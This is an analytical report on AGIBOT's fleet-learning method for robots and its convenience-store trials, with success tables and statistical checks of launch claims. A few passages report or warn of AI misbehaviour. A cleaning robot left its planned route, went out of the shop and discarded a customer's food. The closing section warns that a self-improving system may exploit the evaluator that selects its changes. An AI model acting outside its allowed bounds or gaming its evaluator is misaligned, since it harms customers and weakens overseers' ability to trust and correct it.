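In a test with 16 robots packing phones, the researchers switched off the search and used all successful runs equally. The policy fell from 79.2% to 64.2%, although the theorem's second inequality predicts a rise. With the search switched on, it reached 86.7%. The search clearly helped, but a policy that copies its own successes over many steps can get worse, and the theorem does not explain why.

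### When the search points to the wrong lesson

The method is weakest when no robot has yet succeeded in the situation that caused the failure. FERT sets no maximum distance for a match, so it retrieves the ten nearest runs even if they have little to do with the problem. If a screw falls on its side and no robot has ever picked one up from there, the search will probably return runs in which the screw went in cleanly. Training on those runs may prevent another fall, but it won't teach the robot to pick up a fallen screw.

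A larger fleet makes a first success more likely. If a recovery works once in 100 attempts, 16 attempts have a 15% chance of including one, and 96 attempts have a 62% chance. But if the policy never tries the movement it needs, more robots do not help, and a person would have to demonstrate it. On two of the five jobs, the eight-robot fleets ended with a worse policy than they started with, and the researchers suspect the fleets had collected too few kinds of success.

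A different problem arises when the mistake happens long before the attempt ends. If the robot leaves the charging cable slightly too high in its compartment, the lid may fail to close two minutes later. The three-second query shows the lid, so FERT increases practice on closing lids even though the cable's placement caused the failure. Strict rules reduce this problem if operators stop an attempt as soon as a step goes wrong, but they help less when the robot gets stuck. The evaluation rules for phone packing count eight seconds without progress as a failure, so a query taken from such an attempt would show only an idle robot.

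More detailed labels would help. The third part of AGIBOT WORLD 2026 marks errors, takeovers and progress within each recording. With labels like these, a search could start from the first error instead of the last three seconds, but someone would have to add them or train a network to do it reliably.

Moments that look alike can also require different actions. After averaging, each cell of the image grid covers 56 × 56 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, so a plug slightly to the left of its socket may have almost the same description as one slightly to the right, even though the hand has to move in opposite directions.

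FERT trains each successful action with the image from its own run, never with the failed robot's image. A bad match therefore wastes practice but doesn't directly teach the wrong movement, which would be worse. The policy works from the full images, which contain more detail than the averaged grid. If the two positions look the same even in those images, the policy will learn both movements and sometimes choose the wrong one.

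The researchers show one search result for each job, and all are sensible. In one, a robot misses the corner of a T-shirt, and the search returns the same fold on shirts of other colours. In another, a robot keeps adjusting the angle of a lid until it topples, and the search returns three successful placements. The researchers selected these examples and do not report how often the retrieved stretches show the right step.

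### The work that people still do

During FERT, operators label the outcome of every attempt, reset the scene and monitor the robots' safety. If an operator marks a failed run as a success, its bad actions become training targets. Marking a successful run as a failure is less harmful, because it only discards a good run and triggers a pointless search.

Resetting the scene takes more effort. After each phone-packing attempt, somebody has to empty the box and return the manual, cable, adapter, case and phone to their places. The largest fleet made 9,834 attempts in just under seven working hours. On average, 65 of its 96 robots were moving at any moment, which leaves about 80 seconds of standing time per attempt. If a person was busy at the robot for half of that time, the run needed the equivalent of about 16 people working throughout. (The researchers do not give the actual number of operators.)

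That would still be far fewer than one skilled operator per robot, and the work needs less training. But the work grows with every robot added to the fleet. *Learning from Fleet Experience* claims only that adding robots does not require a matching increase in expert steering. On a real packing line, much of this work might disappear, because the next empty box would arrive by itself and a quality check could supply the label, but the experiment did not test this.

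### Genie Evolver and AGIBOT's three stages

At the launch event, Ren presented a separate product for each stage of learning. Shanghai Observer's *从“惊艳演示”到“持续作业”* (2026) reports that GO-3 Preview provides general skills, the Genie Evolver platform makes chosen tasks more reliable through post-training that combines simulation with real robots, and Genie Master accumulates experience after deployment. AGIBOT had already divided learning this way when it presented GO-2 in April, describing pre-training, post-training and a "data feedback loop".

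CEL is hard to place in one of these stages. The paper presents it as learning during deployment, and Wallstreetcn describes a cycle in which working robots supply the experience for further deployment. Xinhua's *百台机器人如何“向同伴学习”？* (2026) calls the experiment a prototype validation, which is more accurate. All the training robots were at one site, repeated one job at a time and had people to reset their tables. That is post-training by the usual definition, though a company could later use the same method in customers' factories.

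It is also unclear whether CEL is part of Genie Evolver. AGIBOT's platform combines simulated and real practice, while FERT used only real robots. CEL could be the real-robot half of the platform or a separate research project. The boundary with the third stage is also unclear, because Shanghai Observer says that recordings from deployed robots can improve the action policy too. It reports that this brought a gain of 17.7% over supervised fine-tuning alone on some difficult tasks, but does not name the training method.

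FERT could probably work with a model like GO-3 Preview. FERT needs a frozen image encoder for the search and a way to imitate successful actions, and GE-Act 2.0 has both. GE-Act 2.0 could also use the failed attempts that FERT throws away, as its inverse dynamics model already uses failed attempts in pre-training.

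## What training on up to 96 robots achieved

The experiments in *Learning from Fleet Experience* cover five jobs, all on AGIBOT's two-armed G2 robot. The researchers trained a separate π0 policy for each job.

| Job | Main difficulty | What counts as success | Largest FERT fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arranging | Flexible stems swing as the arm moves | Two roses and a leaf are in an upright vase, which the robot has not shifted by more than 2 cm | 16 |
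| Clothes folding | A T-shirt changes shape at every touch | The robot makes the prescribed folds in order and smooths the shirt | 16 |
| Phone charging | The plug has to line up with its socket | The charger is in the power strip, the cable is out of the phone and the phone is in position on its box | 16 |
| Stool assembly | The screws are small and need a screwdriver | Both screws are correctly seated and tight | 32 |
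| Phone packing | The job has ten steps, and an early error can spoil a later one | All the contents are in place and the box is fully closed | 96 |

The charging job ends with the phone unplugged, despite its name. A robot fails if it skips a step or changes the order, even if the result looks right. In flower arranging, a single missed grasp at the vase ends the trial.

The researchers tested each policy 120 times, 60 on each of two G2 robots that had supplied no training data. Robots of the same model differ slightly in calibration and wear, so this shows whether a policy works on robots it was not trained on. This is easier than the 100-task suite for GE-Act 2.0, which used unfamiliar rooms and objects. In this test, for example, the T-shirts came in the same three colours as in training.

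### Success after each stage of training

| Job | After demonstrations | After human corrections | After FERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arranging | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Clothes folding | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Phone charging | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Stool assembly | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Phone packing | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% |
| Average | 36.3% | 81.0% | 97.3% |

Across all five jobs, FERT reduced failures from 114 in 600 trials to 16. Nearly half of that reduction came from phone charging, where failures fell from 48 to 3. Flower arranging had little room to improve, and its one additional success is no evidence that FERT helped there.

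For phone packing, 79.2% is 95 successes in 120 trials and 98.3% is 118. The researchers use Wilson intervals to show which true success rates are compatible with such counts. If p is the measured rate and n the number of trials, the 95% interval is:

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

This gives 71.1% to 85.5% before FERT and 94.1% to 99.5% after it. The ranges are well apart, so luck in the trials can't explain the improvement. They don't include how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training. The range after FERT is still wide for a factory. A line that packs 1,000 phones a day would have about 5 to 59 failed boxes a day.

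### Other methods and human operators

The researchers compared FERT with two other ways of improving the same starting policy. RLT leaves π0 unchanged and uses reinforcement learning on one robot to train a small additional network that adjusts π0's actions. RECAP learns from recordings of several robots and uses a second network to judge actions. Unlike FERT, both methods used further human corrections. Six people also did the jobs by remote control under the same rules, with 20 trials per person for each job.

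| Job | RLT | RECAP | People by remote control | FERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arranging | 95.0% | 95.0% | 90.8% | 99.2% |
| Clothes folding | 88.3% | 91.7% | 82.5% | 98.3% |
| Phone charging | 75.8% | 82.5% | 71.7% | 97.5% |
| Stool assembly | 80.8% | 85.0% | 83.3% | 93.3% |
| Phone packing | 85.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 98.3% |

FERT has the highest score on every job, but it also trained on far more attempts. For phone packing, RLT trained on about 40 attempts on one robot, with people intervening about 40% of the time, while FERT's 96 robots made 9,834 attempts. With only 16 robots, which would have made roughly 1,600 attempts at the same pace, FERT reached 86.7%, barely ahead of RLT. A company with one robot and a skilled operator would probably do better with RLT. FERT makes more sense for a company with many robots and few people who can steer them.

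The RECAP comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers simplified the method. The original improves the policy over several rounds, but they ran only one. They also replaced its broadly trained general network with a small one trained separately for each job. On phone packing, RECAP had 90 successes, against 95 for the policy it started from, a difference small enough to be chance.

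FERT beat the average human operator on all five jobs, but the operators varied widely. At phone packing, one succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts and two succeeded in 19. On every job, at least one operator succeeded 19 or 20 times, so the policies were not clearly better than the best operators. The operators were also controlling a robot remotely. The researchers did not test people packing phones with their own hands, who can feel whether the lid fits.

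### Which parts of FERT made a difference

The researchers tested which design choices mattered by changing one setting at a time and retraining on phone packing with 16 robots. The starting policy succeeded 95 times.

| Version | Successes in 120 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full FERT | 104 | 86.7% |
| No search for similar moments | 77 | 64.2% |
| Search, but without the extra second at each end | 69 | 57.5% |
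| Priorities fade faster (factor 0.80, normally 0.88) | 85 | 70.8% |
| Priorities fade more slowly (factor 0.95) | 99 | 82.5% |
| New policy sent out every 100 training steps (normally 500) | 90 | 75.0% |
| New policy sent out every 1,500 steps | 96 | 80.0% |

Leaving out the extra seconds hurt performance at least as much as turning off the search, as one would expect if the most useful part of a retrieved run comes just after the match.

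The effect of the fading factor is more surprising. At 0.80, a priority halves after about three searches instead of five or six, and there were 19 fewer successes with this small change. Either FERT is sensitive to its settings or its results vary a good deal between training runs, and one run per setting isn't enough to tell which. Either way, a company applying FERT to a new job will probably need to train more than once.

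With 16 robots, even the full version's advantage over the starting policy is uncertain, because a gain of nine successes would occur by chance about one time in eight. The improvement on phone packing is convincing only with the larger fleets.

### The effect of fleet size

All the FERT fleets for phone packing started from the same policy, and every robot collected data for the same length of time. The attempt counts for the smaller fleets in this table are estimates based on the 96-robot run, which averaged 102 attempts per robot.

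| Robots | Attempts | Successes in 120 | Rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 410 | 61 | 50.8% | 59 |
| 8 | about 820 | 85 | 70.8% | 35 |
| 16 | about 1,640 | 104 | 86.7% | 16 |
| 32 | about 3,280 | 111 | 92.5% | 9 |
| 64 | about 6,560 | 114 | 95.0% | 6 |
| 96 | 9,834 | 118 | 98.3% | 2 |

Failures fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of robots. A fleet 24 times as large had about one-thirtieth as many. The pattern is more regular than the success rates suggest, since those seem to level off as they approach 100%. The last drop, from six failures to two, is the least certain because it could easily be luck.

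On all five jobs, training with the smallest fleet produced a lower score than the starting policy, although for flowers and clothes the difference was only two or three trials. Training with two robots lowered the phone-charging score from 60.0% to 40.0%, while training with four raised it to 90.0%. Stool assembly didn't improve until the fleet reached 16 robots. A company therefore can't assume that training with a few robots will bring even a small part of the benefit of training with a hundred.

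A larger fleet adds variety, because each robot has its own calibration and table, but it also adds attempts. The design does not separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of more attempts. The store for successful runs also grows, from a capacity of about 100 phone-packing runs with four robots to about 2,400 with 96.

The earlier stage with human corrections hints that variety matters. Stool assembly fell from 63.3% to 1.7% when the corrections came from a single robot, but rose to 80.0% when they came from four. The researchers suspect that the policy had adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. A shortage of data might also explain the drop, because a network trained for a long time on a few recordings tends to memorise them.

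Running 16 robots for six times as long would largely show whether the gain came from the quantity of data or from the differences between robots. If the 16 robots matched the 96-robot result, quantity would be the main cause, and a small company could run fewer robots for longer. If they stayed near 86.7%, the main cause would be the differences between robots. The reverse experiment would use 96 robots but keep only one-sixth of each robot's attempts.

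Results from training on human corrections did not keep improving as the fleet grew. On stool assembly, success fell from 80.0% with eight robots to 63.3% with 16, possibly because there were too few people to watch them all. On phone packing, it rose only from 65.0% to 67.5%. But when the researchers pooled the phone-packing corrections from all their fleets, the policy reached 79.2%. This suggests that more corrections still helped on that job, and that each run may have collected too few.

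### What happens when a robot fails

Large fleets also have more breakdowns. The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour's break for lunch, and something went wrong about every 22 minutes. A fault-tolerant asynchronous training system (FATS) kept the rest of the fleet working.

The policy itself runs on six cloud servers with 48 graphics processors, which also do the training. A robot sends its three camera images, about 0.45 MB in total, and receives a chunk of actions. It keeps the recording of the whole attempt on site until an operator has labelled it, then uploads it as a single record of about 1.58 GB. The fleet finished 24 attempts a minute, so the uploads needed:

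24 × 1.58 GB / 60 s ≈ 0.63 GB per second, or about 5 gigabits per second

The connection to the cloud could carry 30 gigabits per second, more than enough for the robots' images and actions.

At 11:24, robot 20 lost contact with a motion sensor in its mobile base. After such a fault, FATS keeps the robot's place in the fleet and replaces the program that controls it. It ends the old program even if that program might only be slow, so the robot loses at most one attempt. The unfinished recording exists only at the robot's site, so it doesn't get into the training data. FATS then starts a new program and rebuilds its connections.

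An action computed for the old program may still be on its way from the cloud at this point. If the new program carried it out, the arm would respond to a scene that no longer exists. The recording would also pair the action with the wrong images, and nothing would report an error. To prevent this, FATS labels every request and reply with the program it belongs to, and the new program discards replies meant for the old one. Robot 20 took 11 minutes to restart and was collecting data again at 11:37. The other robots carried on throughout.

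During the day, 22 robots had a total of 30 faults. Some shared a cause, such as a computer that ran out of memory and stopped four robots together. Counting faults that began within two minutes of each other as one event leaves 19 events in 6.88 hours, which gives the figure of 22 minutes. The robots lost 8.3 of about 660 robot-hours to faults, or 1.3%. People still had to repair hardware, and the four robots that stopped together at 17:17 did not return.

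If every fault stopped the whole fleet, the share of time left for collecting data would be:

A = 1 / (1 + N · λ · t)

N is the number of robots, λ the number of fault events per robot-hour (0.0288 here) and t the restart time. With 96 robots and a five-minute restart, A is 81.3%. With 1,024 robots it would fall to 28.9%, because faults would come more often and each would stop more robots. Restarting only the affected robot keeps the expected loss at 1.3% for any fleet size, as long as individual robots don't fail more often. The calculation leaves out failures of the cloud servers or the connection to them, which could stop every robot.

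FATS gained more from letting the robots work at their own pace than from handling faults. The researchers replayed the day's timings as if each policy update had to wait for one attempt from every robot, and found that the fleet would have collected 33% as many attempts as it actually did. Even with every pause replaced by that robot's typical pause, it would have collected 78% as many, because some attempts take longer than others.

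### The launch figures

Accounts of the launch give a larger improvement than the paper does. Leiphone's *具身下半场怎么打？* (Qi, 2026) reports that training with 100 robots raised success from the 50% range to 98%, but doesn't name the job or the stage of training. According to the paper, the site can support 100 robots, which explains Leiphone's figure, but the largest training run used 96. Xinhua's "nearly 100" is accurate.

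The 50% is harder to trace. The closest figure for phone packing is the 50.8% that FERT reached with four robots, so the launch claim probably compares a fleet of four with a fleet of 96, both after training. AGIBOT has not confirmed this. The 50% cannot be the starting point of the 96-robot run, which was 79.2%, or the packing policy's success rate after demonstrations alone, which was only 1.7%.

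If so, "from 50% to 98%" is easy to misread as the improvement from the robots learning from one another. The four-robot policy had started at 79.2% and got worse. More than half of the apparent 47.5-point gain would only reverse the decline from training with too few robots, and the improvement over the starting policy is 19.2 points. Guangming Online's *96台机器人“组团学习”，具身智能规模化落地有新解法* (2026) gives the clearer comparisons, from 79.2% before FERT to 98.3% after it, and from 86.7% with 16 robots to 98.3% with 96.

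Some news reports also differ from the paper in smaller ways. The paper's counts add up to 16 failures in the 600 final trials, or 97.3% success, while Wallstreetcn reports 15 failures and 97.5%. The average lead over human operators was 16.7 percentage points and the largest was 25.8, on phone charging, but Ziniu News gives 16.7 as the largest. Only phone packing used more than 32 robots, though a short notice by TMTPost, *智元发布CEL群体经验学习* (2026), reads as if 96 had trained on all five jobs.

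### Earlier work with robot fleets

When AGIBOT presented GO-2 in April 2026, it already described collecting data across fleets, training in the cloud and improving policies online in real environments. By July, Yao Maoqing was describing a reinforcement learning system with about a hundred real robots, according to DoNews's *智元姚卯青：模型与数据飞轮，是物理AI持续进化的关键* (2026). The CEL experiments may have used the same site, although FERT itself is a form of imitation.

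AGIBOT's research page also lists a framework for updating vision-language-action models online across a fleet, with significant improvements "within hours". The description fits SOP, which Pan and colleagues published in 2026. One of its developers, Chuankang Li, also worked on CEL. SOP already let robots work at their own pace and sent updated policies back to them, so those parts of CEL are not new. But SOP learns from human interventions as well as from the robots' own attempts. *Learning while Deploying* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, adds reinforcement learning and keeps the interventions.

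CEL's contribution is to remove the human corrections from the last stage and to show that the method still works with 96 robots. It is unknown whether removing them has drawbacks, because the researchers did not compare FERT with SOP or *Learning while Deploying*, or run a 96-robot fleet in which people continued to correct mistakes. Such a fleet might reach 98% in fewer hours, but it would need many more skilled operators.

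Some other projects aim to reduce the work that CEL leaves to people. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour et al., 2025) describes a model that predicts how many steps remain until a task is complete. Robots used this prediction to detect success, so they could practise with little supervision. Such a detector could take over the labelling in CEL, but people would still have to empty the boxes.

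*RL-100*, a project by the Shanghai Qizhi Institute and several universities, puts more emphasis on endurance. It applies reinforcement learning to real robots for jobs like pouring and juicing, and reports about seven hours of continuous service. In the CEL tests, 60 phone-packing trials at two to three minutes each come to only two or three hours of work per robot. A motor that slowly overheats or a camera that drifts out of position might not affect the results in that time, but could over a full shift.

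## Learning from mistakes in a working shop

The robots in the CEL experiments repeated one job at a time, and people reset the scene after every attempt. In a shop, customers move the goods and interrupt the work, so a problem may never recur in quite the same form. AGIBOT tested learning under these conditions in a Shanghai convenience store before it launched GO-3 Preview. A few days after the launch, it livestreamed six G2 robots working in a store for 24 hours.

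### Two reports of improvement

According to Shanghai Observer, a G2 robot completed 28.6% of its workflows on the first day, and the rate settled at 85.7% after the fifth day. The tasks included packing hot food, fetching goods and restocking shelves. Leiphone reports that a robot's success rate in dealing with a blocked hook rose from 20% to more than 80%.

The hook figure is the success rate of a single attempt at one awkward step, while the five-day figure covers whole workflows of several kinds. If every workflow had included the hook, a robot that succeeded there in only 20% of attempts could not have completed 28.6% of its workflows without retrying, though one retry would have raised the limit to 1 − 0.8² = 36%. The blocked hook may well have helped keep the first-day rate low, because restocking was among the tasks, but neither outlet connects the two figures.

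Ziniu News reports that the robot failed to hang goods on a small hook because a label blocked its head camera's view. The robot then moved its left hand close to the hook, used the camera on that wrist to see the hook, and hung the goods with its right hand.

The robot could already move its left arm, use the wrist camera and hang goods, so it only needed a new plan that combined these abilities. That makes a large gain from very little experience plausible. FERT, by contrast, needed thousands of attempts to improve the movements themselves.

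### How Genie Master handles a failure

The new plan came from Genie Master, an agent framework that AGIBOT released on 27 October 2026. An agent framework is software that lets a large model plan a long job, use other programs and check the results. ITHome's *智元发布具身Agent框架Genie Master* (2026) reports AGIBOT's claim that robots using Genie Master find the causes of their failures and adjust their strategies without human demonstrations or debugging.

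Ziniu News and Xinzhiyuan's *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026), an enthusiastic account of the livestream, describe the process. For the hook, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Genie Master plans the job. For restocking, it decides which bag to take first, how to grip it and how to turn the wrist afterwards.
2. It passes each step to an action model such as GO-3 Preview, which turns the step into arm movements.
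3. The robot reports the result. If the bag is not on the hook, the report is supposed to include information about the reason.
4. Genie Master looks through its records for the cause, in this case the blocked head camera.
5. It changes the plan so that the left wrist camera finds the hook before the right hand moves.
6. It resumes the job where the failure interrupted it and stores a record of the case.
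7. After working hours, a large model reviews the day's records and writes reusable strategies into long-term memory.

Steps 2 and 3 use what AGIBOT calls the Embodied Execution Protocol (EEP), a common format for messages between the planner and the robot. Its four kinds of interface are capability, guidance, feedback and continuity. Their names suggest that they describe to the planner what the robot can do, pass instructions down, return results and keep track of unfinished work. Xinzhiyuan contrasts this with older systems, in which the planner could instruct the robot to hang up the goods but received no information about why it had failed.

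The process depends on a correct diagnosis. If the bag slipped because the gripper was loose, a better view of the hook would not help, and the next attempt would probably fail too. A wrong diagnosis can seem to work if the second attempt succeeds by luck, and Genie Master would then store a useless strategy as a good one. The trial reports contain no information on how often the diagnoses were right.

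### Stored strategies and retrained models

AGIBOT divides learning after deployment into two parts, which it calls Harness RSI and Policy RSI (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Harness RSI changes stored strategies. A harness is everything around a model that helps it do a job, such as its instructions, tools and memory. Policy RSI retrains the action model with data from the shop.

After the hook failure, the nightly review produced a strategy, which Xinzhiyuan paraphrases as using the wrist camera first when something blocks the view of a small target. Another robot could follow this strategy the next day when hanging up a towel or a headphone cable, without having to fail first. The strategy changes the instructions Genie Master gives, but not the action model's parameters.

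For Policy RSI, the system collects records of problems, the adjustments made and the results, then uses them to retrain the action model. After retraining, the robot might bring its wrist camera close to a hook without an instruction from the planner. Acting without the planner should be faster, and retraining can also improve movements that a change of plan would not fix. AGIBOT's Ren Guanghui said opening a cabinet was the hardest task for the robot that fetched goods. A stored strategy could help that robot find the handle, but if it pulls too weakly or at the wrong angle, the model needs training.

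The rise from 28.6% to 85.7% most likely came from stored strategies and better plans. Shanghai Observer attributes it to a robot running Genie Master. It then describes retraining on the shop's recordings as a further possibility and reports a separate result for it, a 17.7% gain on difficult tasks. This suggests that GO-3 Preview's parameters did not change during the five days, though AGIBOT has not confirmed this.

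Other researchers have also built systems that let a robot improve without retraining its underlying models. *Embodied-Harness* (2026) pairs an Actor, which carries out the task, with a Reflector, which examines the evidence from each attempt, looks for causes of failure and writes guidance for the next one.

People may also have contributed to the improvement. East Money's *机器人便利店24小时“打工” 具身智能求解落地真实场景* (2026) reports that Ren told reporters that early on, orders failed, the system didn't update order statuses, and robots got in one another's way. If such faults counted as failed workflows on the first day, repairing the ordering software would have raised the success rate without the robot learning anything. Xinzhiyuan also reports that technicians found the fetching robot idling and gave it a timed patrol. AGIBOT's claim of improvement with no human in the loop may be true of the hook strategy,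 but not of every change to the system.

### What seven trials could show

None of the reports gives the number of attempts behind the five-day result. The two rates match 2/7 and 6/7 after rounding, so each condition may have had only seven attempts, though it could also have had 14, 70 or any other multiple of seven. With fewer than 185 attempts, only multiples of seven can produce a rate that rounds to 28.6%.

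The table applies the Wilson interval, the same formula used for the phone-packing results, to two hypothetical counts that are not data from the trial.

| Attempts per condition | Successes on the first day | Successes later | 95% interval, first day | 95% interval, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 6 | 8% to 64% | 49% to 97% |
| 70 | 20 | 60 | 19% to 40% | 76% to 92% |

With seven attempts, the intervals overlap. A robot with a constant success rate of 57% could have done badly on the first day and well on a later one. If the success rate had not changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about one time in ten. With 70 attempts and the same observed success rates, the probability would be less than one in a billion.

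In a middle case, the later figure may combine several days, since Shanghai Observer reports that the rate was stable after the fifth day. If the robot made seven attempts on the first day and seven on each of three later days, it would have succeeded in 2 of 7 attempts at first and 18 of 21 later. Chance alone would produce such a gap only about one time in a hundred. AGIBOT could settle the matter by publishing the number of attempts per day.

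These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. In a shop, a single cause, such as a label that hides the same hook all morning or an ordering fault that lasts an hour, can easily spoil several attempts in a row. If the failures in seventy attempts came from three underlying problems, those attempts would be much weaker evidence than the seventy independent attempts assumed in the table.

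More attempts would not show what caused the improvement. Over the five days, engineers may have fixed software, and shop staff may have learned to place goods within the robot's reach. To separate these effects from the robot's learning, AGIBOT could save the first-day version and run it again after the fifth day, alternating with the improved version on the same shelves. If the old version still completed about 29% of its workflows, most of the improvement would have come from the robot's stored experience. If it completed 70%, most would have come from changes outside the robot's memory.

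### The 24-hour run

The livestreamed run began at 10 a.m. on 2 November in a store of less than 100 square metres in Shanghai's Xuhui district. The shop stayed open to customers, and AGIBOT invited people to make the robots' work harder. *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu* (Łysoń, 2026) describes how they mixed ordinary cola with sugar-free cola, swapped packets of chewing gum and blocked the aisles with boxes. TechSpot adds that participants shook a container while a robot was trying to pick food out of it.

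By the end, AGIBOT had counted 1,730 completed tasks and judged four of the six robots fit for the job:

| Robot's main job | Tasks counted | Number | Average per hour | AGIBOT's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Customer receptions | 683 | 28.5 | Fit |
| Fetching | Items fetched or delivered | 369 | 15.4 | Fit |
| Shelves | Restocking and patrols | 277 | 11.5 | Not fit |
| Coffee | Cups made | 147 | 6.1 | Fit |
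| Cleaning | Tables cleared | 128 | 5.3 | Not fit |
| Hot food | Breakfast orders | 126 | 5.3 | Fit |

Many reports give the 1,730 tasks and the 683 customers as separate achievements, but the total already includes the customers:

369 + 277 + 147 + 128 + 126 = 1,047

1,047 + 683 = 1,730

The 683 receptions may also include some people more than once, because *机器人便利店24小时营业，在真实场景中学习成长* (Sun Qing and You Fujun, 2026) counts receptions, not individual customers. It attributes the figures to the company.

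The 1,730 tasks over 24 hours average 72 an hour, or 12 for each of the six robots. Without the receptions, the average is 43.6 an hour, or 8.7 for each of the other five robots. The lower figure gives a better idea of the amount of physical work, although a patrol past the shelves still counts the same as making a coffee.

Neither rate measures how fast the robots can work. The coffee robot made a cup about every ten minutes on average, but it could only make coffee when somebody ordered it, and few people order coffee in the middle of the night. Łysoń calculates the same 12 tasks per robot-hour and warns against using it to measure productivity, because nobody outside AGIBOT knows how long each robot was actually working or how difficult the tasks were.

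The totals also leave out failed attempts. Whether the robot is ready for many shops depends on whether it fetched the 369 items in, say, 380 attempts or 700. AGIBOT measured success rates, including success at the first attempt, according to Ren's remarks in Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026), but the published totals do not include them.

### Why two robots failed

The greeting robot received the best customer ratings. The fetching robot kept up during busy periods, even when customers cancelled orders. The hot-food robot passed too, although it occasionally dropped a corn cob.

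AGIBOT judged the shelf robot a failure because it rarely started work on its own and couldn't keep up with the store's pace. It could do some difficult work, such as noticing that a visitor had swapped packets of chewing gum and returning them to their places. But it was weak at deciding when a shelf needed attention, which depends more on the planner than on the action model.

The cleaning robot made a more worrying mistake when it came across a full rubbish bin during the night, left its planned route and went out of the shop. Earlier it had thrown away food that a customer had not finished with. Better arm movements would not have prevented either error. To clear a table properly, a robot has to judge whether a customer has finished with a half-eaten sandwich, and a coat hanging on the chair may mean they have not.

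The grades are AGIBOT's own judgement. Xinzhiyuan lists four criteria: time on duty, number of services, performance across the shifts and customer ratings. It does not give the pass marks, so "four out of six" can't be compared with a result from another shop.

The robots recovered from some mistakes mid-task during the run. For example, one dropped a sponge cake after gripping it with the wrong force, then adjusted its gripper and tried again. But a single day offers little evidence of longer-term learning. AGIBOT's nightly review takes place after the shop closes, and this shop stayed open. Even if the review ran during the night, the published figures are not split by hour, so they do not show whether the robots did better the next morning. AGIBOT's claim to have tested Physical RSI in a real business therefore depends mainly on the earlier five-day trial.

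### Human help and the Worken

Ren told Gasgoo that AGIBOT recorded how often people took over from the robots, how long recovery took and how much of the time the system was available. The day after the run ended, Łysoń noted that the company had not published complete, independently verified data on human interventions, downtime or costs. TechSpot also found no information on charging breaks, maintenance or human assistance.

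Ten short takeovers in 24 hours would be impressive, but 200 would mean that people were helping more than eight times an hour. Xinzhiyuan says the robots had no shop manager beside them during the night shift, but an operator could still have been watching from elsewhere.

The Worken should, in principle, account for such help, because its formula counts only autonomous hours. Leiphone gives the rules for each term. Robots that are offline, broken or under maintenance do not count as active, and time under remote control does not count as autonomous. The output ratio is 1 if the robot produces as much acceptable work per hour as a standard worker.

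Suppose that a robot makes 40 acceptable cups of coffee in an eight-hour shift. For two of those hours a person steers it remotely, and it makes 16 of the cups in that time. A standard worker makes ten cups an hour. The robot made the other 24 cups in six autonomous hours, or four an hour:

Worken = 1 robot × 6 hours × (4 / 10) = 2.4

The calculation has to exclude the person's cups as well as the person's hours. If it removed the two hours but kept all 40 cups, the output ratio would be 5/10 and the result would be 1 × 6 × 0.5 = 3.0, which is 25% too high.

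Dividing the 24 cups by a standard worker's ten cups an hour also gives 2.4. For a single job, one Worken is the amount of acceptable work that a standard worker does in an hour. A robot that works twice as long at half the speed gets the same total.

A standard worker's output is hard to define in a shop because it depends on the number of customers. If we assume for illustration that a barista can make 30 cups an hour, the 147 cups from the livestream count for at most 147 / 30 = 4.9 Worken. But a human barista on the same shift would have had the same customers and also made only 147 cups. By that standard, the robot's output ratio would be 1, and it could score up to 24 Worken for a full day of autonomous work. AGIBOT would have to choose one of these standards before anyone could compare a quiet shop with a busy one.

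The number of active hours is also uncertain. The four shifts in Xinzhiyuan's timetable add up to only 13 hours and 20 minutes, and it is unclear how much each robot worked between shifts. Without the autonomous hours or a standard for output, nobody outside the company can calculate the Worken for the 24-hour run.

The unit also leaves out the people who support the robots without steering them. When an engineer restarts a program or moves a fallen box, the robot's Worken drops only because the robot stands still, and the engineer's wages are not counted. Leiphone reports that AGIBOT already needs only one support worker for every ten robots, Hu's year-end target, and now aims for one for every thirty. A shop owner would need both this ratio and the Worken to work out what the robots cost.

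### Whether the improvement is recursive

"Recursive self-improvement" usually suggests a system that gets better at improving itself. Robotics researchers now use the phrase more loosely. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) cites a five-level scale that runs from carrying out improvements to improving the improvement process. It also notes that several groups apply the term to systems whose model stays frozen while the surrounding software changes.

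Machine Heart's *具身RSI的真假之争* (2026), which promotes a competing system from the company Xingyan, usefully divides Physical RSI into three levels. At the lowest level, a system searches for a better solution to one task by resetting the scene and trying again. At the second, a robot adapts during a single run. At the highest, it turns problems that recur across tasks into improved tools or skills, keeps them for later use and tests whether they help with new tasks.

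The robot that dropped the sponge cake and corrected its grip adapted during a single run. The hook strategy goes further, because the system kept it for other robots and goods. It would reach the highest level if it worked in those other cases. Towels and headphone cables are plausible examples, but AGIBOT has not published success rates with and without the strategy for either.

To show recursion in the stricter sense, the trial would have to show that the robots were learning faster over time. The reported rate rose for five days and then stayed at 85.7%, which looks like ordinary learning that levels off. This does not disprove recursion, since robots solve the easy problems first and a rate close to 100% has little room to rise.

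A direct test would give the robot a series of new tasks of similar difficulty and count the attempts it needs for each. If the robot needed 50 attempts to reach 80% success on the first task and only ten on the tenth, the stored experience would be making later learning easier. A second robot with an empty memory would also have to attempt the tenth task, in case that task was easier than expected. Until AGIBOT runs such a test, "learning from experience on site" describes the results better than "recursive self-improvement".

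Ren says robots must handle rare exceptions and adapt to a new store from a few examples before they can work unattended in many shops. The five-day trial did not test the move to a new store. Stored advice about one shop's shelves could raise the success rate there but be useless, or even misleading, in another.

### Checks on what the robots learn

A robot that changes its own behaviour can learn the wrong thing. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) warns that a change may exploit the evaluator that the system uses to select it. Each accepted change becomes part of the starting point for the next round, so errors can build up.

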